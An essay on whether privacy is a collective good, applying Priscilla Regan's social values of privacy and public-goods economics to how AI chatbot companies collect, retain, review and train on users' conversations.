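# Privacy as a Collective Good in AI Developers' Training Data and Evaluation Logs

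## What AI developers collect, keep and share

Privacy is a person's or group's protection from unwanted observation and unwanted use of information about them. Most privacy law treats it as an individual interest that each person may trade away. In 1995 the political scientist Priscilla Regan argued in *Legislating Privacy* that it also has a social value, and that part of this value works like a public good, such as clean air, which no one can secure alone. Companies that build large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now hold a great deal of writing by and about people, many of whom have never used a chatbot. Whether Regan's argument applies to these companies depends first on what they collect, how long they keep it and who else can read it.

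### Three kinds of data

Scraped web text is writing that a developer's software copies from the open internet. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the company draws on public webpages, forums, blogs and posts, avoids sources it knows to be behind paywalls, and filters out spam, hate speech and sites that aggregate personal information. OpenAI acknowledges that it "incidentally" collects personal information because much of the web is about people. A website's owner can block OpenAI's crawler with a standard control file, but the people a page describes can't. In some jurisdictions they can object afterwards, and OpenAI then asks for details such as their name, the relevant web addresses or examples of what the model wrote about them.

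A conversation log is the stored record of what a user and an AI system wrote to each other, along with any attached files and account data. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the content may include prompts, files, images, audio, video and data from services the user has connected. The company also records the user's IP address, device and general location.

An evaluation log is a record of a test of an AI system: the inputs, the outputs, any actions the system took and the scores it got. Researchers write many test inputs themselves, and the resulting logs may not describe any real person. But developers also evaluate their models on real conversations. OpenAI has outside contractors review ChatGPT chats for model evaluation, as Tech Times UK reported in *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). Once a contractor has scored a chat,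 it is part of both a conversation log and an evaluation log.

Training data is the text, images and conversations that a model learns from. Developers assemble it from scraped text, conversation logs, and material that they license, pay people to write or generate with their own models.

### Privacy as control

The lawyer and political scientist Alan Westin gave the best-known version of the individual view in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), which defines privacy as the claim of individuals, groups or institutions to decide for themselves when, how and how far information about them reaches others. On this definition, privacy depends on who decides, so a woman loses some privacy if her doctor tells one neighbour about her illness without asking, but none if she tells the whole town herself.

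Notice and consent puts this idea into practice. A company publishes a description of what it does with data (the notice), and each person accepts it explicitly, or often just by using the service and not objecting (the consent). *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a Stanford University study (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), traces the American version to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer regulator, which can require businesses to give notice of their practices and then hold them to it. Consumers have to find out what a company does and decide whether to accept it, but they rarely read the notice. The term "individual consent framework" covers all rules that make a use of data legitimate through notice to each person and that person's agreement or failure to opt out.

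European law lets a company process personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that people's rights do not outweigh. OpenAI relies on this provision for the personal information in its training data.

### One chat, step by step

Suppose Ruth has a free ChatGPT account and has never changed its settings. Her sister Helen has just learned that she has Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder. Ruth tells ChatGPT about the diagnosis, names Helen, asks how to tell their parents, and uploads a photograph of the clinic's letter. Helen does not use ChatGPT and does not know about the chat.

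OpenAI receives the text and the photograph, along with Ruth's IP address and device details. If Ruth has connected her phone's address book, OpenAI also has Helen's contact details, because it uploads the whole book and checks it for people who might later sign up. So far only software has handled the chat. Ruth agreed to OpenAI's terms when she opened the account, but nobody has asked Helen to agree to anything.

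The company then stores the chat on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the chat stays there until Ruth deletes it, and OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. If the photograph has been saved to her file library, she has to delete it separately. OpenAI may keep a deleted chat for security or legal reasons, and it does not delete a copy that it has already de-identified (stripped of details that point to the user) and detached from Ruth's account. Helen cannot delete the chat herself. She could file a privacy request, but only if she knew the chat existed.

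OpenAI uses software to detect conversations that may involve dangerous behaviour, and its staff can read those, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). Ruth's question would probably not be flagged, but people may still read it. OpenAI lists four reasons why authorised staff and outside service providers may open a user's content: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix faults, to handle legal matters, and to improve the model. Ruth's settings control only the last of these. She could have switched it off, so in a weak sense OpenAI has asked her permission. Helen again has had no say, and detaching Ruth's account from the chat does little to protect Helen, because her name and diagnosis are in Ruth's messages and the photographed letter.

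Under the default setting, OpenAI may also train on the chat. The company states in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it first takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training datasets. It also states that opting out protects new conversations, so if Ruth opts out next month, that protection will not cover the chat about Helen. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, and users cannot delete anything from them. Who can see the chat after training is disputed. OpenAI maintains that its models keep no copies of what they learned from, while King and colleagues cite research in which models reproduced personal data.

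Outsiders may see the chat if Ruth shares a link to it. For a time OpenAI let search engines index shared chats, but it withdrew the feature after a public backlash. A court or the police may also demand the chat, because conversations with a chatbot lack the legal privilege that covers conversations with a doctor. TechSpot cites a *Washington Post* review that found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years, and reports that OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times the figure for the same months of 2024. These numbers are small for a service of ChatGPT's size, though litigants sometimes want logs in bulk, as the news publishers suing OpenAI did. Disclosure can also protect a person discussed in a chat. In Florida, OpenAI contacted the FBI about a user who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend, and the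 police then identified the woman.

OpenAI says it does not sell users' data or share their conversations with advertisers. But *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports a lawsuit in which a California resident alleges that tracking code on the ChatGPT website sent users' queries and identifying information to Meta and Google without consent.

### Present defaults for consumer accounts

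Ruth's experience would differ somewhat with another company's chatbot. On OpenAI's Free, Plus and Pro plans, data sharing is on until the user turns it off (*What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?*). Google sets out its terms in the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, sets out its terms in several help pages, mainly *How long do you store my data?* and *Is my data used for model training?* The table shows the terms as of early December 2026.

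| | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Claude (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Yes, if the user's setting allows it |
| Ordinary retention | Until the user deletes the chat | 18 months; the user can pick 3 months, 36 months or no limit | User can delete at any time; de-identified training copies last up to 5 years |
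| Private mode | Temporary chat: no training, copy kept up to 30 days | Temporary chat: no training, copy kept 72 hours | Incognito chat: no training |
| Still open to use with training off | Whole conversations that the user rates | The last 24 hours of chats, if the user sends feedback | Rated conversations; chats flagged for safety review |
| Longer retention | De-identified copies; security and legal needs | Chats that human reviewers have read: up to 3 years | Flagged chats: up to 2 years; their safety scores: up to 7 |
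| Business accounts | No training by default | Separate terms | Separate terms |

Rating an answer is the easiest way to trigger an exception to an opt-out by accident. If a user who has opted out clicks a thumbs-up, OpenAI can train on the entire conversation. Anthropic stores the entire rated conversation for up to five years.

Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to outside reviewers. This hides the user's identity from the reviewers, but it also means that Google no longer deletes the chat when the user clears their activity. OpenAI's exception for de-identified copies works the same way.

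Anthropic and outside observers describe the company's policy in the first row differently. Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users had explicitly opted in. That August it announced new terms and gave existing users until October 8 to make a selection in a pop-up window, after which they had to make one to keep using Claude (Anthropic, 2025). The company says it uses chats "if you choose to allow us". *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), written for the Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes in online terms, describes this as a move from opt-in to opt-out, since the new terms let the company train unless the user disables the setting. Both descriptions are partly right, because Anthropic did ask existing users to choose instead of relying on a buried setting, but its terms now allow training by default.

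### The Stanford comparison

King and colleagues have made the fullest comparison of these policies so far. They covered the six American companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, these companies had nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened new accounts to see what a new user would see, collecting 28 documents in all. They coded the documents by hand, and a second team member checked each person's work. Their categories came mainly from the California Consumer Privacy Act, the strongest of the American state privacy laws.

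The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumer chats by default. For Amazon, the only evidence is a notice in the chatbot's interface. Its written policies did not address the matter, and the study's summary table marks it as "Not Specified". Microsoft offered an opt-out and was the only company to describe removing names, phone numbers and similar identifiers from chats before training. Meta offered no clear way to opt out. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Four of the six appeared to train on the chats of users under 18, though Google did so only where the teenager had opted in. Business customers were typically exempt from training by default, which the researchers call a two-tiered system.

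Much of this was hard to find. The researchers had to read six documents to learn what OpenAI did with chats, and for nearly every company, linked pages disclosed practices that the main policy left out. The researchers also object to the name of OpenAI's training switch, "Improve the model for everyone", which they read as an attempt to make users feel guilty for opting out. Here the developer appeals to the common benefit as a reason to give up data, while the argument for privacy as a collective good uses it as a reason to protect data.

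A study of policies can show only what companies disclose and reserve the right to do, and policies change. Anthropic's switch came just before publication, and the study accounts for it. As part of the switch, Anthropic extended its retention of training chats to five years and, according to *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026), renamed its notice on model training the "Non-User Privacy Policy", acknowledging that non-users are involved. The study's text and table were inconsistent on whether Google offered a clear opt-out. Google now states explicitly that turning off "Keep Activity" stops training on future chats, except for feedback. OpenAI now lets a parent manage the training setting on a linked teenager's account, but a proposed class action filed in October 2026 alleges that it trained on the chats of millions of young users without valid consent, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Accused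 Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*.

### The lawsuit over contractors' review

In 2025, only Google and OpenAI discussed human review for training in the policies the Stanford team read. In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked internal documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and to rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. Someone who works with the prompts doubted that users imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

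The same month, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action, asking to represent everyone in their position. As Law360 reported in *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations are, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of them without users' consent. Cox's reporting supports the claim about outside reviewers, but the figure of millions comes from the plaintiffs. The claim about consent is harder to judge, since King and colleagues found that OpenAI's policies already mentioned human review in May 2025 and warned users to leave out anything they would not want others to see. The answer may depend largely on whether a warning that few people read counts as asking for consent.

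Even if the plaintiffs won everything they wanted and OpenAI had to get every user's explicit consent before contractors read their chats, Ruth could consent and her chat would still include information about Helen. If Regan is right, privacy in such a case may be something people have together or hardly at all. This may be true of scraped text, conversation logs and evaluation logs, or only of some of them. If it is true, it also matters who looks after this shared good when a few companies, rather than the communities concerned, hold the records.

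## Regan's three social values of privacy

Regan (1995), in *Legislating Privacy*, asked why the United States Congress had taken so long to pass privacy laws and why the laws it did pass were weak. She examined the legislative record on computerized databases, wiretapping, and polygraphs. In each case, the people who worried about the technology described privacy as an individual right, much as Westin had. They got hearings this way, but Regan concluded that individual rights were a poor basis for legislation, and she developed her account of privacy's social value in response.

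### Why the individual view lost in Congress

Congress began investigating federal computer files in the mid-1960s and passed the Privacy Act in 1974. Government agencies argued that computerized records made them more efficient and helped them catch fraud, which benefits every taxpayer. The Act lets people see and correct their own files. But the Senate's plan for a permanent privacy commission shrank to a temporary study group, so enforcement fell largely to individuals, who first had to find out that an agency had misused their records.

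Police and prosecutors made a similar case for wiretapping, arguing that it helped control crime. A 1968 law restricted wiretapping but also gave the police a legal procedure for it. In 1986, telephone and computer companies that wanted customers to trust their new services helped Congress extend the law's protection to email.

Employers defended polygraphs as a way to stop employee theft. In 1988, more than twenty years after the first hearings, Congress barred most private companies from testing job applicants, though it exempted government employers. Unions supported the ban, and its backers focused much of their argument on the polygraph's unreliability and on fairness at work.

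In all three debates, legislators set one person's right to privacy against a benefit to everyone, and most favored the benefit. The law professor Nehf has similarly written that people who discuss information privacy as an ordinary consumer problem end up weighing individual rights against society's interest in law enforcement, efficient government or commerce.

Regan proposed to put a social interest on privacy's side as well. She expected this to change the terms of debate and which groups would support a bill. Her three cases can't establish that it would, because none tested a fully social argument, and well-organised opponents might have delayed a better-argued bill too. The polygraph ban gives her view some support, because unions backed it as a protection for workers in general.

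### Common value

Common value means that everyone values some privacy and shares some idea of what it is. Regan compared this with freedom of conscience. People with opposed religious beliefs all have an interest in the right to hold their own beliefs, and people who want very different amounts of privacy can likewise share an interest in a right to privacy.

Regan's later evidence came from opinion polls. *Privacy as a Common Good in the Digital World* (Regan, 1999) cites a 1997 Harris survey in which more than half of people who did not use the internet said that better protection of their personal information would make them more likely to start. Over half of those already online worried that someone would link the sites they visited to their email address and tell a third party. Answering such a poll takes little effort, and Regan acknowledges in the same paper that most people pass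 up privacy options such as an unlisted phone number.

The backlash against OpenAI's indexing of shared chatbot conversations is some evidence that many people who had never met had made the same assumption about who would read their chats.

People can share a preference for something without it being a shared good. Almost everyone wants shoes that fit, but one person's shoes don't benefit anyone else, and a shop can sell them one pair at a time. If common value were the only value Regan identified, privacy might be the same kind of good. But she describes public value as something beyond what privacy is worth to individuals, whether singly or "in common", so she does not infer the other two values from common value. Common value mainly helps to explain why a privacy law could win voters' support.

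Mead (2017), in *A Socialised Conceptualisation of Individual Privacy*, asks what interest one person has in another's privacy. Part of the answer is assurance, because if the courts protect one person's privacy, everybody else has reason to expect the same treatment. One person's protection therefore matters to others, although it gives them confidence in a rule rather than any extra privacy.

Mead also discusses a more concrete link, from the case the model Naomi Campbell brought against a newspaper for publishing details of her treatment at Narcotics Anonymous. One of the judges, Lord Carswell, observed that publication might discourage other people who attended the meetings. Mead ranks this concern below a general social interest because only a small group shares it. For AI records, it may matter more than assurance does, since a leaked chat about a support group would have the same effect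 on the other members. In a sample of 27 British privacy cases, however, Mead found that judges explained the value of privacy almost exclusively in individual terms.

### Public value

Privacy has public value, in Regan's sense, because it supports democratic politics. She argued in 1995 that a political community needs its members to have something in common, and that the more they know about one another's lives and thoughts, the more they notice their differences. In her view, citizens who can keep some of this information private find it easier to meet as equals and form a public.

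By 1999 Regan was relying on a more familiar reason, which lawyers call a chilling effect. The internet could make political discussion easier, but she thought people were unlikely to join in if they believed someone was monitoring their words, even for purely administrative purposes.

Suppose a civil servant wants to ask a chatbot how to report corruption in her ministry. She knows that company staff can read some conversations and that a court can demand them. If she decides not to ask, she may be no worse off, or even better off. But citizens who would have wanted to know about the corruption lose out, and they couldn't have prevented this by changing their own privacy settings.

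Goldfus, in *Privacy and the Common Good*, objects to the argument from commonality. Goldfus argues that people who mix only over what they share tend to grow more extreme and to react with more hostility when they meet someone different, so privacy that hides differences could split a society further. Goldfus grants that the evidence on whether social media creates such "echo chambers" is far from conclusive. The objection still seems strong enough to make the 1995 reason doubtful on its own. It weakens the 1999 reason much less, because people who fear monitoring may stop expressing the differences that Goldfus wants others to encounter.

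### Collective value and the two claims in it

Collective value is the most original of the three and the hardest to define. Under the 1999 definition, new technology and commercial pressure make it hard for a person to keep any privacy unless everyone else has "a similar minimum level" of it. Above that minimum, people can have as much or as little privacy as they like. Regan also writes that privacy is "rapidly becoming" a collective value, so this is a claim about a trend, which could hold for telephone calls but not for diaries.

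Regan makes two claims here. The first is that privacy has features of what economists call a public good. In *Legislating Privacy*, she argues cautiously that it is not easy to provide privacy to one person without others enjoying it too, and that a certain minimum of privacy may be indivisible because of how information and communication systems are designed. For example, if engineers build a telephone network so that operators can listen in, that design limits every caller's privacy. Fairfield and Engel (2015) later took up this first claim in *Privacy as a Public Good*, using experimental evidence on how groups cooperate.

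The second claim is that each person's privacy is at risk unless everyone else has some too. Regan asks whether there will be less privacy for all if some people give theirs up, if some abuse it, or if organisations entice people to part with it.

Either claim could hold without the other, though both make privacy sound like something people must have jointly. Suppose an AI developer improves the security of the servers where it stores conversation logs. Every user with chats on those servers benefits, one user's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's, and the company could hardly secure the system for a single customer. The protection is close to indivisible among these users, so the first claim holds. The second doesn't, because someone who runs an AI model on her own laptop and keeps her chats there has her privacy whether or not the company secures its servers.

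Polygraphs show the reverse. An employer can test nine job applicants and excuse the tenth, so protection from the test is divisible. But if the other nine agree to the test, the tenth will look as though she has something to hide, and she can refuse only by risking the job. The same would happen if employers started asking applicants for their chatbot histories. Each applicant could refuse, but refusing would become riskier as more of the others agreed. This kind of privacy is divisible, unlike clean air, but one person's share of it still depends on everyone having a minimum.

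The two claims also call for different remedies. Where the first holds, someone has to protect the whole group, because individuals tend to leave it to others. Where the second holds, the law may have to stop organisations from asking, even when the person they ask is willing to agree. Congress did this when it banned most private employers from requesting polygraph tests. A rule that only required consent would not have helped the tenth applicant.

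Ruth's chat about Helen fits the second claim better than the first. OpenAI could delete only the passages about Helen, so her protection is divisible, but she lost her privacy through Ruth's choice. This shows that Helen's privacy depends on what her sister discloses, but not that it depends on everyone having a minimum level of privacy, which is Regan's larger claim.

### The shopping mall

To find where this dependence begins, Regan compares the internet with a shopping mall. In an ordinary mall, visitors can see roughly how much privacy they have, and they can change it. A shopper who wants more can come by bus, shop at odd hours and pay cash, while one who wants less can wear a name tag. One shopper's choice does not affect the others' options, so at this stage privacy is an individual matter, as Westin described it.

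Then the management installs hidden cameras. All the shoppers now have less privacy, and they can no longer easily tell how much they have. If the management did this because a few people had used their anonymity to misbehave, their choices have reduced the privacy of everyone who comes later. Regan compares this to the way polluters affect the air that other people breathe.

Chatbot companies have moved in the same direction. Because some users seek help with crimes, developers screen chats for danger and may keep flagged ones for longer. This leaves users who have never asked for anything dangerous with a little less privacy. In both examples, the damage comes from people who abused their privacy. The usual worry about training data is instead that people give their privacy away, and the mall example does little to support that worry.

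Regan doubts that misbehaviour explains much of the surveillance. She draws on the sociological idea of a "risk society", in which institutions sort everyone they deal with into trustworthy and untrustworthy. The knowledge they collect never makes them feel secure, because it reveals new uncertainties, which lead them to collect more. On this account, the cameras would have arrived anyway, and earlier visitors bear little of the blame. That weakens the comparison with polluters, because the main cause of the loss is the mall's management rather than the combined choices of shoppers.

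### Why individual choices leave too little privacy

The last part of the 1999 paper contrasts the incentives of individuals with those of organisations. Individuals usually make choices about privacy while doing something else, such as buying a book or sending a message, and the record is a by-product. They have limited time and knowledge, so they settle for an option that is good enough, generally the default.

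Regan uses the *New York Times* website, which had one of the better privacy notices of the period, to illustrate how little help people get in protecting their privacy. The link to the notice was at the bottom of the home page, in smaller and paler type than the copyright notice. On the registration form, the box agreeing to promotional email was ticked by default. Protecting one's privacy can also have drawbacks, since an unlisted phone number keeps out old friends as well as salespeople.

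Information is a resource to organisations, so they collect, reuse and trade as much of it as they can unless their reputation or their customers hold them back. A company that restrains itself takes on costs that its competitors avoid, and Regan expects it to win few extra customers. She concludes that people will end up with less privacy than social norms and their own stated preferences call for.

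These predictions have held up well for chatbots. Regan would expect both the default training that King and colleagues found across the industry and Anthropic's 2025 change of terms. The exemption for business customers also fits, because a large customer that objects can take a lot of money elsewhere.

Most of this argument would work equally well if privacy were a purely individual good. If the problem is a buried setting with a bad default, a better default fixes it for each user separately. Regan says something close to this when she recommends browser tools that would make privacy choices easy and routine. The collective part of the argument concerns the companies. Each may be willing to collect less if the others do, but none wants to go first, so a rule that binds them all could achieve what no company will do alone.

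People who distrust a website give it false details, and an organisation that distrusts its users collects more data to check on them. Regan borrows the phrase "spiral of mistrust" to describe this. Users who lie only to protect themselves may therefore bring closer monitoring on everyone, including honest users. This is a better example of dependence than the mall, but the paper's only evidence that people lie or hold back comes from public-opinion surveys and anecdotes, and it doesn't measure how organisations respond.

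### What Regan kept and changed

The 1999 paper repeats the book's three definitions but changes the framing of the third. Regan now uses the term "common good" for collective value, which is easy to confuse with common value. She calls the argument for collective value "more complex" than the others and presents it as a series of questions. She also compares flows of personal information to shared resources such as fisheries, and assumes that no single firm controls much of the network.

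Regan revisits the subject in *Privacy and the common good* (2015) and keeps collective value as a distinct category. Her references reflect how much had changed online, with studies of teenagers on social networks and essays on big data. She also cites the economist Ronald Coase's essay on lighthouses. Lighthouses are a textbook example of a public good, but Coase found that private parties had built and run them in England. His finding matters for privacy because it shows that calling something a public good does not settle who should provide it. Regan took up the question of government's role again in her 2016 reply to Fairfield and Engel.

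Regan's policy conclusion has not changed. In *The Fertile Dark Matter of Privacy takes on the Dark Patterns*, Mulligan, Regan and King (2020) call for regulation that shapes the corporate, social and political setting in which people make choices, with the aim of protecting the collective and public value of privacy. They argue that privacy's political strength comes from its "economic dark matter", meaning values such as dignity, fairness and the collective value itself.

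### Etzioni: privacy against the common good

Communitarians such as the sociologist Amitai Etzioni hold that liberal societies give too much weight to individual rights and too little to shared obligations. *A Liberal Communitarian Conception of Privacy* (Etzioni, 2012) treats privacy and the common good as legitimate concerns, neither of which automatically takes priority. So far, this is the same balancing that went badly for privacy in Congress.

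Etzioni's more interesting argument is that privacy can damage the common good directly. Communities keep order largely through informal pressure, such as a raised eyebrow or an awkward question, which works only if people can see what others are doing. He imagines a chemical that turns the water blue around anyone who urinates in a swimming pool, so that nobody would need to call the police. In a more serious example, neighbours can do something about domestic violence if they feel free to ask about bruises. Without this visibility, he argues, the state will have to do more of the watching, and do it more coercively.

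Solove (2011), in *Why Privacy Isn't Merely an Individual Right*, replies along the same lines to Etzioni's earlier work. Suppose the government wants to track the phone of a man it suspects of smuggling weapons. If a judge weighs only his privacy against everyone's safety, safety will win nearly every time, even if he is innocent. But the government's power to track phones without proper oversight affects everyone who carries one, and Solove argues that their interest should be weighed too. He takes from the philosopher John Dewey the idea that society protects individuals because it benefits from doing so. The judge would then be weighing one social interest against another.

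This reply corrects the way Etzioni sets up the balance but leaves the outcome open, since tracking may still be justified when the social interest in privacy is given its full weight. It also does not address the point about informal pressure. Regan's account has trouble with that point too, because a high minimum of privacy for everyone would also apply to violent husbands.

Etzioni's argument, though, justifies less scrutiny of AI records than it first appears to. The people he wants to see more are parents, neighbours and colleges, who know the person concerned and whose penalties, in a liberal society, are usually light. A contractor rating chats without usernames can't show disapproval to the people who wrote them. When OpenAI contacted the FBI about the Florida user who described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend, the result may well have been good, but it involved the state, and Etzioni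 hoped neighbourly pressure would reduce the need for that. Etzioni also believes that customers and employees need better protection from corporate surveillance in many areas, with exceptions such as rental companies tracking how fast customers drive.

### The objection from surveillance studies

Scholars in surveillance studies, who examine how institutions watch and categorize people, object from the opposite direction. Some, including the political scientist John Gilliom, think privacy is too individualistic an idea to be worth repairing and would replace it with other values. A harsher version of the objection is that privacy helps surveillance, because the companies that profit from personal data now use the language of privacy and offer choices that make the collection look legitimate.

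Consumer chatbots are good evidence for the harsher version. OpenAI trains on users' chats by default, but its training switch lets it tell them that they are in control. The switch does nothing for Helen, and it gives Ruth a reason to feel she has dealt with the matter.

One practical reply comes from Colin Bennett, a political scientist who has defended the concept of privacy. He points out that citizens can already use privacy laws and regulators, while a replacement concept would start with neither. Regan offers a second reply. She agrees that the individualistic conception failed but draws a different conclusion, because a right to a minimum level of privacy that everyone has together is not a right to be left alone. If that is coherent, individualism belongs to one theory of privacy and not to privacy itself.

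Regan's reply does not cover everything that worries surveillance scholars. Much of their concern is with unequal treatment, such as an insurer or a police force sorting people into good and bad risks. An organisation could give everyone the same minimum of privacy and still sort people unfairly using information that this minimum doesn't protect. Regan's three values explain why everyone should have the same minimum, but someone who objects to the sorting also needs a principle of equality.

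## Non-rivalrous and indivisible goods and harms

Regan compared part of privacy's social value to clean air, the usual example of a public good. Whether the comparison fits AI developers' records depends on how economists define a public good and on what people would be sharing. "Privacy" can refer to the records, the safeguards around them, or a general freedom from being watched, and these are different kinds of good.

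### How economists define a public good

The modern theory of public goods dates from 1954, when the economist Paul Samuelson described "collective consumption goods" (Pickhardt 2009, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* quotes his definition, in which one person's use involves "no subtractions from any other individual's consumption", a property economists now call non-rivalry. If Bob eats a grain of rice, Sally can't eat the same grain, but both of them can enjoy the same symphony.

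The economist James Buchanan expressed the contrast algebraically in *Which Goods Should Be Public?*, a chapter of a 1968 book. Let X be the total amount of a good available to a group, and x₁, x₂, … xₙ the amounts available to each member. For a purely private good, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, so a larger share for one person leaves less for the rest. For a purely public good, X = x₁ = x₂ = … = xₙ, so everyone has the whole amount.

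Harms can also be non-rivalrous and indivisible. In an earlier chapter, *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, Buchanan allows that a person's enjoyment of a public good may be "positive or negative". Factory smoke is a public bad because one resident breathing it leaves no less for the neighbours, and no resident can escape it alone.

Richard Musgrave, another economist, added a second criterion in 1959. A good is excludable if someone can keep other people from using it. A landowner can fence off a field, but if Bob pays for a streetlight, he can't stop Sally from walking home by it. Economists usually reserve the term "public good" for things that are both non-rivalrous and non-excludable. The two criteria together give four types:

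| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalrous | Private good: food, clothes | Common-pool resource: fish stocks |
| Non-rivalrous | Club good: a film in a cinema | Public good: national defence, clean air |

A good can move from one category to another. Radio broadcasts were non-excludable until digital technology let broadcasters shut out people who hadn't paid. Law matters as much as technology. In Buchanan's example, woodland is open to every hunter if landowners can't prosecute poachers, and much closer to a private good if they can.

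For privacy, it is more useful to define "indivisible" more strictly than Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler do in their textbook *The Theory of Externalities, Public Goods and Club Goods* (1986), where it is a synonym for "non-rivalrous". In the stricter sense, a good is indivisible if nobody can provide it to one member of a group, or take it away from one member, without doing the same to the rest. Buchanan describes fully indivisible goods this way, as allowing "no increase or decrease in the quantity available for one person independently". A film is non-rivalrous but divisible, since an usher can remove one viewer. Clean air is both non-rivalrous and indivisible, since even a resident who would accept dirtier air gets the clean air.

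Whether a good is indivisible also depends on the group. Spraying against mosquitoes helps all the families in a small suburb together, but it does nothing for a suburb on the other side of the city. Anyone who says that privacy is indivisible therefore has to specify the group that shares it.

### Records, safeguards and freedom from observation

Conversation logs are non-rivalrous. OpenAI can train on a user's chat about someone else's illness, a contractor can read it and a court can demand it, and none of these uses leaves less of it for the others. But OpenAI can refuse access, so the log is a club good. Scraped text is closer to a public good, because anyone can read an open webpage until its owner adds a paywall.

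The non-rivalry of data is, if anything, a reason to share the records more widely rather than to protect anybody's privacy, because an extra reader costs almost nothing and economists generally consider it wasteful to exclude people from a non-rivalrous good. Nor does it show that privacy is a public good, because data and privacy are different things.

Safeguards differ in whether they can be divided among users. Server security covers all of a company's users together. A company can, however, exempt business customers from training by default and require everyone else to request the exemption. Legal rights often apply only within one jurisdiction.

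The best candidate for a public good is a social condition in which people can generally talk, read and move around without anyone keeping a record. One person's enjoyment of this condition leaves no less for others, and may leave more, since a shopper who pays cash stands out less when many other people do too. Its wider benefits are also hard to withhold from anyone. A journalist followed by the police has lost her own privacy, but she still benefits when sources talk freely to other journalists, because she learns what those journalists publish. Privacy in this sense is close to Regan's public value. It is also the vaguest candidate, and it would be hard to say whether a country had more of it this year than last.

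The harms differ in the same way. If a chatbot told a stranger about Helen's diagnosis, the harm would fall on Helen and perhaps a few relatives. If civil servants stopped asking chatbots how to report corruption, every citizen would lose something, and one citizen's loss wouldn't reduce another's. A single conversation log could lead to either kind of harm.

### Regan's comparison with fisheries

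In her 1999 paper, Regan considered whether personal information might be a common-pool resource instead. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom uses this term for a resource system so large that it is difficult, though not impossible, to keep people from benefiting from it. Ostrom separates the system, such as a fishing ground, from the units people take out of it, such as fish. Regan treats the flow of information about people's movements and purchases as the system, and organisations as the users who take from it. Like the water in a stream, this flow has no clear owner. It also needs renewing, because old or inaccurate records are of little use. Anything that improves the flow therefore helps every organisation that draws on it.

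Regan then explains why the comparison fails. Many boats can work the same fishing ground, but as Ostrom puts it, "The fish harvested by one boat are not there for someone else." By contrast, any number of organisations can hold a record of the same purchase, reuse it and combine it with others.

Regan argues that organisations can overuse personal information even though they can't use it up. One company's use of a record may make it less valuable to another, and people may come to resent the trade in their data. She draws on Kenneth Laudon, who described the "information environment" as polluted, even toxic. Her example is telemarketing calls, which arrive at dinnertime, force people to screen their phones and arguably make everyone a little ruder. The comparison with pollution is better than one with overfishing because pollution is a problem of excess.

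The fishery comparison has a further problem. People manage a fishery for the benefit of those who fish, and in this comparison the companies correspond to those who fish and the people in the records to the fish. Managing a pool of personal information well would give companies fuller and more accurate records, which might well leave people with less privacy. Regan comes close to this problem when she points out that the person a record describes has no part in what happens to it later.

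In *Privacy, Public Goods, and the Tragedy of the Trust Commons*, a reply to Fairfield and Engel, law professor Dennis Hirsch keeps the comparison to a fishery but argues that the scarce resource is users' trust. A company that exploits its users' data keeps the profit but shares the resulting loss of trust with every other company online, so each has a reason to exploit as much as it can. Trust recovers from moderate exploitation but can collapse if companies exploit it too heavily. *Managing the Ambient Trust Commons* similarly argues that companies need people to keep coming online but make money by exploiting the trust that brings them there.

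Trust fits Ostrom's category of common-pool resources much better than records do, because companies can use it up. But trust is different from privacy, and the article on the "ambient trust commons" moves too quickly from one to the other. People can trust a company because they don't know what it does. If few ChatGPT users imagined that contractors might read their chats, they trusted the company but had less privacy than they thought. Protecting trust gives companies a reason to avoid scandals, which they can do by collecting less data or by keeping quiet about their practices.

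### Fairfield and Engel's dilemma

People may fail to provide a public good even when they would all prefer to have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a radio station that costs 150 to set up and that Bob and Sally each value at 100. If they split the cost, each ends up 25 ahead. If Sally pays for it all, Bob gains 100 and she loses 50. Each is better off not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays and both get nothing. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

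Fairfield and Engel apply this reasoning to privacy. They start by arguing that a person who is careless with data exposes other people as well as herself, including people who never agreed to it. Economists call such a cost to someone outside the transaction a negative externality. The public good that people fail to provide is the restraint that would avoid this cost.

Here "a public good" has the economists' sense, while "the public good" means whatever is best for society. The difference matters for an objection like Etzioni's. If neighbours never ask questions, every household on the street benefits from their discretion and nobody uses it up, so it could be a public good in the first sense. If it also protects a violent husband, it may be against the public good.

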